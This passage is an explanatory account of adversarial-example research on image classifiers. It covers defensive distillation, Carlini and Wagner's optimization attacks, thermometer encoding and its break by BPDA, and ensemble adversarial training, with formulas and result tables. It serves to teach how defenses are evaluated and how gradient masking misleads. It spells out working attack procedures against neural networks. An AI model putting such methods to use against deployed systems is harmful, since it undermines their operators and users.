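For the photograph with logits of 2.0 for panda, 1.0 for gibbon and 0.1 for bus, $f$ starts at 1.0 when the target is gibbon, and falls to 0 as gibbon's logit catches up with panda's. The formula has no softmax, so large logits can't flatten it. In a copy of the network with logits 100 times larger, $f$ would start at 100 and fall 100 times as fast, and a smaller $c$ would compensate.

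The cross-entropy loss, which earlier researchers had mostly used for this purpose, gave the worst results even on ordinary networks. Its gradient averaged about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times as large. A weight on the loss large enough to start the search therefore made the loss far outweigh the distance term later on. Ordinary networks evidently have a mild form of the saturation that distillation makes extreme.

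The value of $c$ also matters for the logit-based function. If $c$ is too small, the objective is lower for the unchanged image than for one that changes class, so the attack fails. On MNIST it rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. If $c$ is too large, the optimizer gives little weight to keeping the change small. With $c$ above 1, the attack on MNIST always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used a binary search to find the smallest $c$ that worked. They also ran the optimizer from several random starting points near the image to avoid poor local solutions.

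To keep the images valid, the optimizer adjusts a variable $w$ for each pixel and sets the pixel to $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. The attack then rounds each pixel to one of the 256 levels an image file can store, and Carlini and Wagner counted a success only if the rounded image still fooled the network.

The parameter $\kappa$ sets how confidently the network must misclassify the input. At $\kappa = 0$, the optimizer gains nothing from raising the target class's logit above the highest other logit, while at $\kappa = 20$, it keeps going until the target's logit is 20 higher.

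The attack had to be adjusted for the other two distances. A count of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the $L_0$ attack runs the $L_2$ attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least, restores its original value and freezes it, and repeats until the $L_2$ attack fails on the remaining pixels. The saliency-map attack works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding them. For $L_\infty$, penalizing only the largest change made the optimizer swing back and forth between pixels. Carlini and Wagner instead penalized every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fell below it.

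All three attacks succeeded on 100% of the images they tried, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, with and without distillation at $T = 100$. They counted a success however large the change was, so the sizes of the changes are the real test. For randomly chosen target classes, the averages were:

| Distance | Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels) | MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
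| $L_0$ (pixels) | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| $L_2$ | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| $L_2$ | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| $L_\infty$ | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| $L_\infty$ | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added "almost no value". This is fair for MNIST but slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where two of the three distances rose by about 80%. Even so, an $L_\infty$ change of 0.023 moves each color value by at most about 6 of its 256 levels, which people would hardly notice.

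Papernot's team had estimated that distillation increased the smallest change needed to fool an MNIST classifier by 790%. With Carlini and Wagner's $L_0$ attack, the average for the easiest target class rose by only 18%, from 8.5 pixels to 10.

They then repeated the original temperature experiment, training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The success rate of the saliency-map attack fell quickly as the temperature rose, just as Papernot's team had found. Under the new $L_2$ attack, there was almost no correlation between the temperature and the average size of the change to the image (−0.05). The original measurements were therefore reproducible, but it was a mistake to treat them as measurements of robustness.

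A transfer test confirmed this without using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a second network. When both networks were ordinary and each was trained on half of the training images, the share that transferred rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% at $\kappa = 40$. Distillation made transfer somewhat harder, since a higher $\kappa$ requires a larger change to the image, but did not prevent it.

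Dividing the logits by $T$ made the optimization method that Szegedy and others had used in 2013 work again, but the fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner wrote, "We are unable to explain this phenomenon." If distillation had only multiplied the ordinary network's logits by $T$, the distilled network would have behaved like the ordinary one after the division, so this failure is further evidence that distillation changed more than the scale of the logits.

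### Later tests of the original defense

Attacks that use only the network's final answer provide an independent check on defensive distillation, because they don't rely on the softmax or the gradient. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced one, the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it step by step toward the original, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified. On MNIST, the median squared $L_2$ distance it reached was 0.0036 per pixel for an ordinary network and 0.0042 for a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 0.0000056 and 0.000013.

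After square roots are taken, the distance was about 8% larger with distillation on MNIST and 52% larger on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ results similarly show a small gain on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10. Two very different attacks therefore suggest that distillation may have made the CIFAR-10 network modestly harder to fool, although both tests used Carlini and Wagner's implementation of the defense. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes a more efficient attack of the same kind, and distillation had little effect on the number of queries that attack needed.

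The saturation effect also occurs without distillation. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained single networks at various temperatures and attacked them at a temperature of 1, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 levels out of 255. On CIFAR-10, raising the training temperature from 1 to 100 increased accuracy from 0% to 94.29% under 20-step PGD, but only from 19.19% to 37.32% under a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

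Xuan and colleagues presented this as a gain in robustness, reasoning that attacking at a temperature of 1 leaves the gradients at full strength. But on a network trained at $T = 100$, the enlarged logits wipe out the gradients at that temperature. PGD was by far the stronger attack on the ordinary network but by far the weaker one on the high-temperature network, a typical sign of gradient masking. The 94.29% is about twice the 46% that Mądry and colleagues achieved with adversarial training at nearly the same budget. Running PGD on the logits divided by 100 would be a simple check for masking.

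### How the authors changed their view

Papernot's team had an attack suitable for testing distillation before they presented the defense. The first version of *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* described the attack in February 2016, three months before the conference, but did not test it on distillation. The attacker starts with about a hundred images, uses the target to label them and trains a substitute network on the results. The attacker then creates new images by changing the old ones in directions to which the substitute is sensitive, and repeats the process. The team used this method to fool a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind on 84.24% of the adversarial images.

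The team's next published result on distillation was the July 2016 report on the fast gradient sign method. Papernot and McDaniel posted it four days after Carlini and Wagner's short paper, which they don't cite. They may not have seen its result in time, but the two groups had been in contact. Carlini and Wagner had asked how the team ran the saliency-map attack, and they include the answer in the short paper. In their report, Papernot and McDaniel describe distillation as a successful defense against both attacks and don't examine why the fast gradient sign method failed.

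The substitute attack on distillation first appeared in the November 7, 2016 version of *Practical Black-Box Attacks*, after both of Carlini and Wagner's papers. A conference published the final paper in 2017. The posting date doesn't show when the team ran the experiment, but for most of 2016 their public work contained only favorable results about distillation.

The team trained MNIST networks with distillation at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100 and attacked each with the fast gradient sign method. The attack failed when it used the distilled network's own gradients, but succeeded at every temperature when it used gradients from an undistilled substitute. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* classifies distillation as gradient masking and attributes the attack's success to the substitute, which still has the gradients that the distilled network lacks.

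This narrows the puzzle Carlini and Wagner had left open. A single step along a substitute's gradient can produce images that fool a distilled network. If dividing the logits doesn't make the distilled network's own gradient equally useful, that gradient's direction at ordinary images is probably misleading too. The two teams' experiments differed in their details, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

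Papernot and his co-authors concluded that defending against the finite changes an attacker actually makes was more promising than defending against infinitesimal changes, which a gradient describes. They compared adversarially trained networks on examples made on a substitute model with a budget of 0.4. A network trained with a budget of 0.15 misclassified 71.25% of these examples, but one trained with a budget of 0.3 misclassified only 10.30%. The survey *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot and McDaniel wrote with others and posted the same month, stated more generally that if a defense interferes with the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's errors, an attacker can evade it by transfer.

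### The redesign

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, conceded that both transfer attacks and Carlini and Wagner's optimization attack evade the original defense. They wrote that distillation destroys the gradients some attacks need "instead of reducing the model's error", referred to its "numerical instabilities", and proposed a new version to address both problems.

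The redesign still trains two networks, but it keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. It therefore gives up the ingredient that had produced nearly all of the original effect. The first network now supplies a measure of uncertainty instead of softened probabilities. For each training image, the defender runs the network $N$ times while randomly switching off some of its neurons, a technique called dropout, and records how much the logits vary:

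$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_{j}\left(z_j^m(x) - \bar{z}_j(x)\right)^2$$

Here $z_j^m(x)$ is the logit of class $j$ in run $m$, and $\bar{z}_j(x)$ is its average over the runs.

The second network has an additional "outlier" class for suspicious inputs, an idea that Kathrin Grosse had already used with Papernot, McDaniel and others to detect adversarial examples. Each training label divides its probability between the correct class and the outlier class:

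$$k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is a weight the defender chooses, unrelated to the $\alpha$ of the saliency-map attack, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest uncertainty in the training set. With $\alpha = 0.9$, an image with half the maximum uncertainty gets a label of 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. Papernot and McDaniel hoped that adversarial examples, which lie away from the training data, would also make the second network uncertain and end up in the outlier class. To deal with very small changes to an image, they added a term to the training loss based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit.

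Papernot and McDaniel tested the redesigned defense on MNIST with $\alpha = 0.9$ and 20 dropout runs per image. It classified 97.28% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and marked fewer than 1% of them as outliers. The attacks were a version of the fast gradient method, the saliency-map attack and an optimization attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. These fooled the undefended network 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time, respectively. The defended network correctly classified or flagged as outliers a large share of the images from the first two attacks, as long as the $L_2$ change was below 4. Papernot and McDaniel noted that changes above about 5 began to alter the digit itself.

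This time Papernot and McDaniel also tested transfer, using adversarial examples made on substitute models with the same architecture and training data as the target. Some substitutes were undefended and others were trained with the redesign. The error rates were similar to those of the white-box attacks, which they reasonably took as a sign that the redesign was less likely to suffer from gradient masking. The same comparison would have exposed the original defense's weakness. However, similar error rates don't rule out a stronger attack that works equally well in the white-box and transfer settings.

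The optimization attack still produced misclassified images when the confidence parameter $\kappa$ was between 2 and 2.5, an "evasion window" that Papernot and McDaniel reported themselves. They called their evaluation preliminary. They had run the two slower attacks on fewer images and had results only from MNIST.

No outside group seems to have published an attack on the redesign. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) mentions it as a fix for numerical instabilities, and *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes its two main components, but neither reports a new test. The evidence for the redesign still comes from its authors' own experiments, which include an attack that partly succeeded.

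## How did thermometer encoding work, and why did it fail?

Four Google researchers, Jacob Buckman, Aurko Roy, Colin Raffel and Ian Goodfellow, invented thermometer encoding. Goodfellow had earlier invented the fast gradient sign method. In *Thermometer Encoding* (2018), they reported that a simple change to a network's input made it much more robust. Unlike Papernot's team, which had taken distillation's vanishing gradients for a sign of smoothness, they knew from the start that their defense would block ordinary gradients, and they built a special attack to get around the problem. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted the paper in January 2018, and another team refuted its robustness claim within days.

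### A staircase in place of a straight line

The defense follows from Goodfellow's view that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too linearly, so thousands of tiny input changes add up to a large shift in the scores. Goodfellow (2017) introduced it in workshop slides under the heading "Linear Extrapolation". A nearly linear model may continue the same trends into regions without training data, where its scores can be both extreme and wrong.

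The network's linear behavior begins at the input, where each weighted sum in the first layer multiplies a color value by a single weight. If the weight is 2, raising the value from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.2 to the sum, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.8. Only later layers can treat the two changes differently. Rounding the color values wouldn't help much, because the network would still multiply each rounded value by one weight, so the sum would follow the same line in small steps.

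Thermometer encoding instead turns each color value into several inputs, each with its own weight. An encoding with $l$ levels replaces the value $x$ with $l$ bits:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad k = 1, \dots, l$$

With ten levels, 0.66 is above the thresholds 0.1 to 0.6 and below the rest, so it becomes 1111110000. The ones fill from the left as the value rises, like the liquid in a thermometer.

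A color value now contributes the sum of the weights of the bits that are on. This sum can rise at one threshold and fall at the next, which is impossible with a single weight. Suppose the sixth bit has a weight of 0.4 and the seventh a weight of −0.9. Brightening a pixel from 0.55 to 0.65 raises the sum by 0.4, and brightening it further to 0.75 lowers it by 0.9.

The paper's subtitle, *One Hot Way To Resist Adversarial Examples*, is a pun on one-hot encoding, which is more common. One-hot encoding also divides the range into levels, but switches on only the bit for the level that contains the value. This discards the order of the levels, so the code for 0.66 differs in two bits from the codes for both 0.74 and 0.06. In the thermometer code, 0.66 differs from 0.74 in one bit and from 0.06 in six, so similar colors still have similar codes.

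### What a small change does to the code

Under the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031, an attacker can move a color value of 0.66 anywhere between 0.629 and 0.691. That range contains no threshold, so the code stays 1111110000 and the network receives the same input. The attacker can raise a value of 0.69 to 0.721, past the threshold at 0.7, which flips one bit and changes the code to 1111111000.

The attacker therefore can't change the encoding of a color value of 0.66, but at 0.69 can change one input by a full unit. In an ordinary network, either input would change by 0.031. If color values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 56% of them, or roughly 1,700 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, would lie within 0.031 of one of the nine thresholds. With 16 levels, the share would be 93%. So the encoding leaves the attacker many bits to flip, and it can only help if the network learns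 weights that make those flips harmless.

*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) finds that how well discretization protects a model depends on whether pixel values form well-separated clusters. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. If a defense uses a single threshold at 0.5, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can raise a pixel from 0.05 to only 0.35, and the defense still maps it to 0. The paper provides mathematical certificates of robustness for MNIST. It finds discretization inadequate for CIFAR-10 photographs, whose colors have no such gaps between them.

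### The attack the authors built

The encoding is flat between thresholds, so, as with rounding, neither the fast gradient sign method nor PGD gets a useful direction for changing the pixels. Buckman's team designed logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), which searches over codes instead of color values, rather than report the failure of these attacks as robustness. The "logits" in its name are scores that the attack assigns to codes, not the network's class scores.

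1. For each color value, the attack lists the codes that the budget allows. A value of 0.69 has two, 1111110000 and 1111111000, while 0.66 has only one.
2. It gives every allowed code $b$ a random starting score $u_b$ and turns the scores into weights with a softmax at temperature $T$. Codes outside the budget get a weight of zero.
3. It feeds the network the weighted average of the allowed codes:

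$$\tilde{\tau} = \sum_b \frac{e^{u_b/T}}{\sum_c e^{u_c/T}}\, b$$

4. The average changes smoothly with the scores, so backpropagation can compute how the loss depends on them. The attack moves the scores in the direction that raises the loss.
5. It lowers the temperature, which pushes the weights closer to 0 and 1, and repeats from step 3.
6. At the end it picks the code with the largest weight for each color value, which gives a legitimate input again.

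If the two codes for 0.69 have equal weights, for example, the network's seventh input is 0.5, which no real image could produce. If increasing that input would raise the loss, the attack raises the score of 1111111000, and that code will probably have the highest score by the last step.

LS-PGA was a serious effort, an iterative white-box attack that took the encoding into account when nobody had a ready-made alternative. The team also combined the encoding with adversarial training, following the method of Mądry and colleagues but generating the training examples with seven steps of LS-PGA instead of PGD.

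### The results and a warning sign in them

The results looked very good. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, a network with thermometer encoding and no adversarial training classified 50% of the test images correctly under LS-PGA. This matched the previous best result, which had required adversarial training. When Buckman and colleagues combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training, they reported a robust accuracy of 79.16%. On MNIST, where there was less room to improve, the best accuracy under attack rose from 93.20% to 94.30%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photographs, and SVHN, a collection of house numbers, they found no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

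The team also ran a transfer test, in which they made adversarial examples using an adversarially trained network without the encoding and tested them on an adversarially trained network with it. The second network's accuracy fell to 67%, about 13 points lower than under the white-box attack designed for it.

Athalye and colleagues later cited this result as a sign that the encoding was obfuscating gradients. A white-box attacker can also use any black-box attack, so the network's white-box accuracy could not be higher than 67%. The headline white-box figure of 79.16% was therefore too high by the team's own measurements.

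Goodfellow was well placed to recognize the problem because he had co-authored the 2016 work that used transfer to expose gradient masking in distillation. In his 2017 slides, he showed a diagram of a substitute attack on a target that is "maybe non-differentiable" immediately before introducing thermometer encoding.

### Keeping the encoding on the way forward only

Three days after ICLR announced its accepted papers, MIT graduate student Anish Athalye put up a web page claiming to have broken seven of the defenses among them, according to a *Wired* article reproduced by Zeus News. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had used a new technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), against thermometer encoding.

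In backpropagation, the forward pass runs the input through the layers and records each layer's output. The backward pass starts from the loss and works back toward the input, multiplying by each layer's derivative. If one layer's derivative is zero, the gradient that reaches the input is zero too. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it replaces that layer's derivative with the derivative of a similar, smooth function.

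The simplest version treats the troublesome layer as if it did nothing. This works for a defense that cleans up an image before classifying it, because the cleaned image is close to the original and the derivative of "no change" is 1. It can't work for thermometer encoding, which turns one number into ten. Athalye and colleagues therefore used a separate ramp for each bit:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

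For a color value of 0.66, the ten ramps have the values 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each of them up to the next whole number gives back 1111110000. (The paper has "floor", meaning rounding down, but that would turn all ten into zeros.) A ramp has a slope of 1 if its bit is on and 0 if its bit is off. The estimated gradient for a color value is therefore the sum of the network's gradients at the bits that are on:

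$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \sum_{k:\; x > k/l} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}$$

Suppose a color value is 0.69 and the gradients at its first six bits are 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4. They add up to 0.7, so the attack brightens the pixel. With a step size of 0.01, two steps take it to 0.71 and switch on the seventh bit. If the gradient at that bit is −1.0, switching it on was a mistake, but the seventh ramp was flat until then, so that gradient enters the sum only now. If the other gradients haven't changed, the sum is −0.3 and the next step darkens the pixel.

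A pixel can move back and forth across a threshold in this way while the attack adjusts the other pixels. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that each step is inexact and that BPDA often takes more iterations than an ordinary attack. The errors matter less over many steps because each step starts from the defended network's true response to a real thermometer code.

### Why a smooth forward pass doesn't work

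A simpler attack replaces the encoding with the ramps altogether and targets the resulting smooth network, but Athalye and colleagues found it many times less effective against thermometer encoding. The network has learned only from zeros and ones but now receives inputs such as 0.56 and 0.06, so its outputs are a poor guide to how it responds to real codes. The ramps also badly distort the size of a change. When a color value goes from 0.69 to 0.71, the seventh ramp goes from 0 to 0.01, whereas the real seventh bit goes from 0 to 1. As a result, the attack can produce an image that fools the smooth network but not the real one.

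The same weakness probably explains much of LS-PGA's failure. Athalye and colleagues called LS-PGA comparatively weak but did not test why. During its search, it feeds the network weighted averages of codes, and it switches back to real codes only at the end. If the weights for a color value finish at 0.6 for 1111110000 and 0.4 for 1111111000, the seventh input is 0.4 during the search and 0 in the finished image. With such rounding errors across more than a thousand color values, the finished image may be much less damaging than the averaged one that the attack optimized. Lowering the temperature shrinks these errors but also weakens the gradient, because the closer the weights get to 0 and 1, the less they respond to the scores.

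LS-PGA has an advantage over BPDA in that it computes a gradient for the bit that would flip, which BPDA leaves out until the bit is on. LS-PGA still did much worse, which suggests that running the real network at every step matters more. The number of steps may also have contributed. Buckman's team trained against seven steps of LS-PGA, while Athalye's team ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations, depending on the defense, until the attack stopped improving.

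### Accuracy before and after the break

Athalye and colleagues ran both attacks on the CIFAR-10 test set with the original budget of 0.031. The last row of the table shows an adversarially trained network without the encoding, which they could attack directly with PGD.

| Network | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
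| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | not applicable | 47% |

The encoding alone gave no protection. Even with the perturbation budget cut to 0.015, its accuracy under attack was 1%, which Athalye and colleagues could not distinguish from that of an undefended network.

Athalye's team reproduced the combined defense's original accuracy of about 80% under the original attack, then reduced it to 30% with a new attack. Because the rebuilt network matched the original result, the 50-point drop came from the change of attack and not from a bad rebuild, which defenders can often blame when their defense is broken. The new attack also stayed within the original threat model, so it counts as a break of thermometer encoding. The evidence covers only CIFAR-10, because the team tested only the harder dataset when a defense made claims on both MNIST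 and a harder one.

The combined defense also did worse than adversarial training alone, 30% against 47%. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to LS-PGA, the attack used in training. An adversarially trained network learns only from the examples its training attack finds. LS-PGA missed the worst ones, so the network learned to resist LS-PGA but remained vulnerable to a better attack. Adversarial training withstood attacks when its creators used it with PGD on ordinary pixels.

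This leaves open whether the encoding itself does harm. Athalye and colleagues don't report training a thermometer-encoded network on BPDA examples, which would separate the effect of the encoding from that of the weak training attack. Such a network might match the 47%, or conceivably exceed it, but the original results are no evidence that it would, because both training and testing relied on LS-PGA.

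Buckman's team intended thermometer encoding to break the network's linearity, but Athalye and colleagues concluded that it instead "shattered" the gradients, their term for making gradients nonexistent or incorrect.

### An attack that needed no knowledge of the encoding

In October 2018, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, attacked the defense without using its gradients or knowing that it had an encoding. They assumed an attacker who can send images to the network and see its logits, which is more access than a black-box attacker usually has. Their target was the adversarially trained thermometer network from Athalye's team, which classified 88.59% of ordinary test images correctly.

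They made eight copies of the CIFAR-10 test set, added a different amount of random noise to each, and recorded the target's logits. Then they trained an ordinary, differentiable network to reproduce those logits. The noise pushes some color values across thresholds, so the recorded logits reflect how the target responds when bits flip. The substitute network can learn this response as a smooth trend, which gives the attacker the gradient that the encoding had removed.

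Hashemi's team trained four substitute models with different noise levels and ran an optimization attack against all four, using Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss. They checked each intermediate image against the target model and kept the smallest successful change. The attack succeeded on all 100 images they tried, with an average $L_2$ change of 2.79. With only one substitute, the success rate was 96% to 99% and the average change was about 3.5.

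These changes are larger than the original threat model permits. Moving all 3,072 color values by the full 0.031 produces an $L_2$ change of only about 1.7. The result therefore isn't a second break under that threat model, but it does show that an attacker can get around the missing gradients without designing an attack for thermometer encoding, which was the point of the diagram in Goodfellow's slides.

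Hashemi and colleagues also ran the older substitute attack by Papernot and others on the same network. This attack uses only the target's predicted labels, not its logits. They started it with 150 images and used the fast gradient sign method on the resulting substitute. With perturbations of up to 8 levels out of 255 (about 0.031), the attack succeeded on 1% of the images. At 64 levels, where people could hardly recognize the pictures, it succeeded on only 69%.

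That test made the network look nearly invulnerable at the original budget, but its true robust accuracy was at most 30%. The transfer test by Buckman's team was far more informative, probably because the team made its adversarial examples on a strong, adversarially trained network.

### How the authors responded

Roy discussed the defense with Athalye's team, who thank him in their paper for his insights. *Wired* reported some "academic back-and-forth" over details of the team's claims about the seven defenses, but little dispute about the broader finding that nobody yet knew how to protect deep networks.

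Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a keynote lecture at a security workshop, that gradient masking withholds a useful gradient but "does not actually make the decision boundary secure". This describes thermometer encoding well. The slide doesn't mention the defense, but it lists the paper that broke it as further reading, next to two earlier papers Goodfellow co-wrote. Goodfellow also warns that accuracies under attack are usually upper bounds.

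Goodfellow accepted the diagnosis in general terms within months, and in 2019 he co-wrote the guide to testing defenses with Athalye and Carlini. The abstract on Google's research site still includes the claim that models with thermometer encoding have consistently higher accuracy on adversarial examples.

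## What did ensemble adversarial training protect against, and where did it stop?

In 2016, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow helped train an ImageNet network on single-step adversarial examples, and it seemed to resist such examples almost perfectly. A year later, they and Florian Tramèr, Nicolas Papernot, Dan Boneh and Patrick McDaniel showed that much of this resistance was gradient masking. The six proposed ensemble adversarial training to avoid this problem, and they claimed less for it than the designers of distillation and thermometer encoding claimed for their defenses.

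### Kurakin's earlier ImageNet model

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, after earlier work had tried it mostly on small images. They trained Inception v3, a deep image classifier, replacing half of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions. For each image they drew a random limit on how much any pixel value could change, up to 16 of the 256 color levels, because a network trained with one fixed limit resisted only attacks of that size.

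When Kurakin's team trained and tested a network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the network correctly classified 88.7% of adversarial images at a perturbation budget of 8 levels, but only 76.6% of unaltered images. The team called this "label leaking". FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the pattern it adds depends on the label, and a network can learn to recognize that pattern.

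The team therefore switched to a variant that doesn't use the correct label. It takes one step toward $y_{LL}$, the class to which the network gives the lowest probability:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y_{LL}))$$

A network trained on these examples classified 73.9% of them correctly at a budget of 16 levels, compared with 29.5% for an undefended network. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 77.6%, less than a percentage point below the undefended network's. But an iterative version of the same attack cut its accuracy to 1.5%, barely better than the undefended network's 0.7%.

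Kurakin and colleagues reported this failure but argued that it mattered less against a black-box attacker, who depends on transfer. Only 13% of the iterative examples that fooled one Inception v3 network also fooled a second one with different starting weights, compared with 56% of single-step FGSM examples. They concluded that the poor transfer of iterative examples gave "indirect robustness" against black-box attacks. But all four networks in their transfer experiments were undefended. They had not tested the defended network on single-step examples made with another network, although single-step examples transferred best.

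### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Tramèr's team ran that test. The defended network misclassified 22.0% of images without any attack, 26.6% when the single-step attack used the network's own gradients, and 36.3% when the adversarial examples were made on another network. An attacker who knew the weights therefore did worse than one who didn't, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

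Their explanation starts from what single-step training minimizes. Ideally, training would minimize the worst loss within the budget. Single-step training minimizes the loss at one point $x_{\text{FGSM}}$, the output of the attack, and this point depends on the weights $\theta$ that training adjusts. The average loss can therefore become small in two very different ways. The network may really be robust, so that no perturbation in the budget causes a high loss:

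$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0$$

Or the attack may have stopped finding the bad perturbations:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues called the latter a degenerate minimum. Suppose an image has a single pixel, the budget is 0.06 and the loss at the original value is 0.1. Darkening the pixel by 0.06 raises the loss to 3, and brightening it by 0.06 leaves the loss at 0.1. If training creates a tiny bump in the loss just above the original value, the gradient there points toward brightening. The single-step attack then brightens the pixel by 0.06, where the loss is still 0.1. Training uses only that loss, so it doesn't correct the loss of 3 at the darker value.

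Measurements on Inception v3 support this account. The single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a strong iterative attack found on the undefended model, but only 7% on Kurakin's adversarially trained version. The cosine similarity between the single-step and iterative perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 on the undefended model to 0.02 on the trained one.

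The single-step examples made on the defended network were also less likely to fool undefended networks. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself, because if the network had only learned to recognize a familiar attack, the examples should still have fooled other networks.

In a later test on CIFAR-10, this depended heavily on the budget. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained networks on least-likely-class examples. At a budget of 16 levels, the network classified 53.5% of images correctly under FGSM but only 0.5% under PGD, the standard iterative attack. A network trained and tested at 8 levels classified 31.5% correctly under FGSM and 23.5% under PGD. Gomes also plotted the loss along the gradient direction. For networks with masked gradients, the loss rose sharply close to the image and then quickly fell, much like the bump in the one-pixel example.

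### A random first step

If the misleading gradients lie only very close to the original image, an attacker can move away before computing one. Tramèr's team built a single-step attack on this idea. It spends part of the budget, $\alpha$, on a step in a random direction and the rest on a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha) \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y))$$

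Here $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is random noise, and the attack uses only its signs. With a budget of 16 levels and $\alpha$ set to half of that, the attack first moves every color value up or down by 8 levels at random. It then computes one gradient at the new point and uses it to move every value up or down by another 8. Each value ends either 16 levels away from the original or back where it started.

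In the one-pixel example, if the random step darkens the pixel by 0.03, the bump is out of reach and the gradient at the new point leads to the loss of 3. If the step brightens the pixel instead, the attack will probably fail.

On ImageNet, the team compared the least-likely-class version of the attack with a plain single step and with two ordinary gradient steps. The table lists the error rates.

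| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, replacing the first of the attack's two gradient steps with a random step made the attack stronger, so the gradient at the original image gave a worse first step than a random direction. On the larger Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps still worked better.

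The 2016 paper concluded that adversarial training makes a network robust to single-step attacks. The new attack also computes only one gradient and stays within the same budget, yet it more than doubled Inception v3's error rate. This result refuted the earlier conclusion, at least for this network, and two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper helped produce it.

The team then trained an MNIST network on examples from the new randomized attack. The network classified over 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step PGD attack.

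### Training on other networks' examples

The degenerate minimum exists because the same weights determine both the network's answers and the quality of the attack. A stronger attack during training would help, but it takes more computation, and Kurakin and colleagues had gained nothing from training on iterative examples. Multi-step adversarial training had worked for Mądry's team on smaller images, but it was not scaled to ImageNet until *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018).

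Tramèr's team instead generated some of the adversarial examples using other networks, which they had already trained and kept fixed. Training the new network can't weaken those examples, because changing its weights doesn't affect the fixed networks' gradients. Since adversarial examples transfer between networks, many of them should still be hard for the new one.

The procedure has three steps:

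1. Train several ordinary networks, preferably with different architectures, and freeze their weights.
2. For each batch, pick the source of the adversarial examples at random. It is either one of the frozen networks or the network in training.
3. Replace half of the batch with single-step examples made on that source, keep the correct labels, and update only the network in training.

The team trained three ImageNet networks this way: an Inception v3 with two frozen sources, another with three, and an Inception ResNet v2 with two. The frozen networks' gradients never change, so a defender can compute them once in advance, and each batch then takes less computation than in ordinary adversarial training. However, the Inception networks needed 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for Kurakin's.

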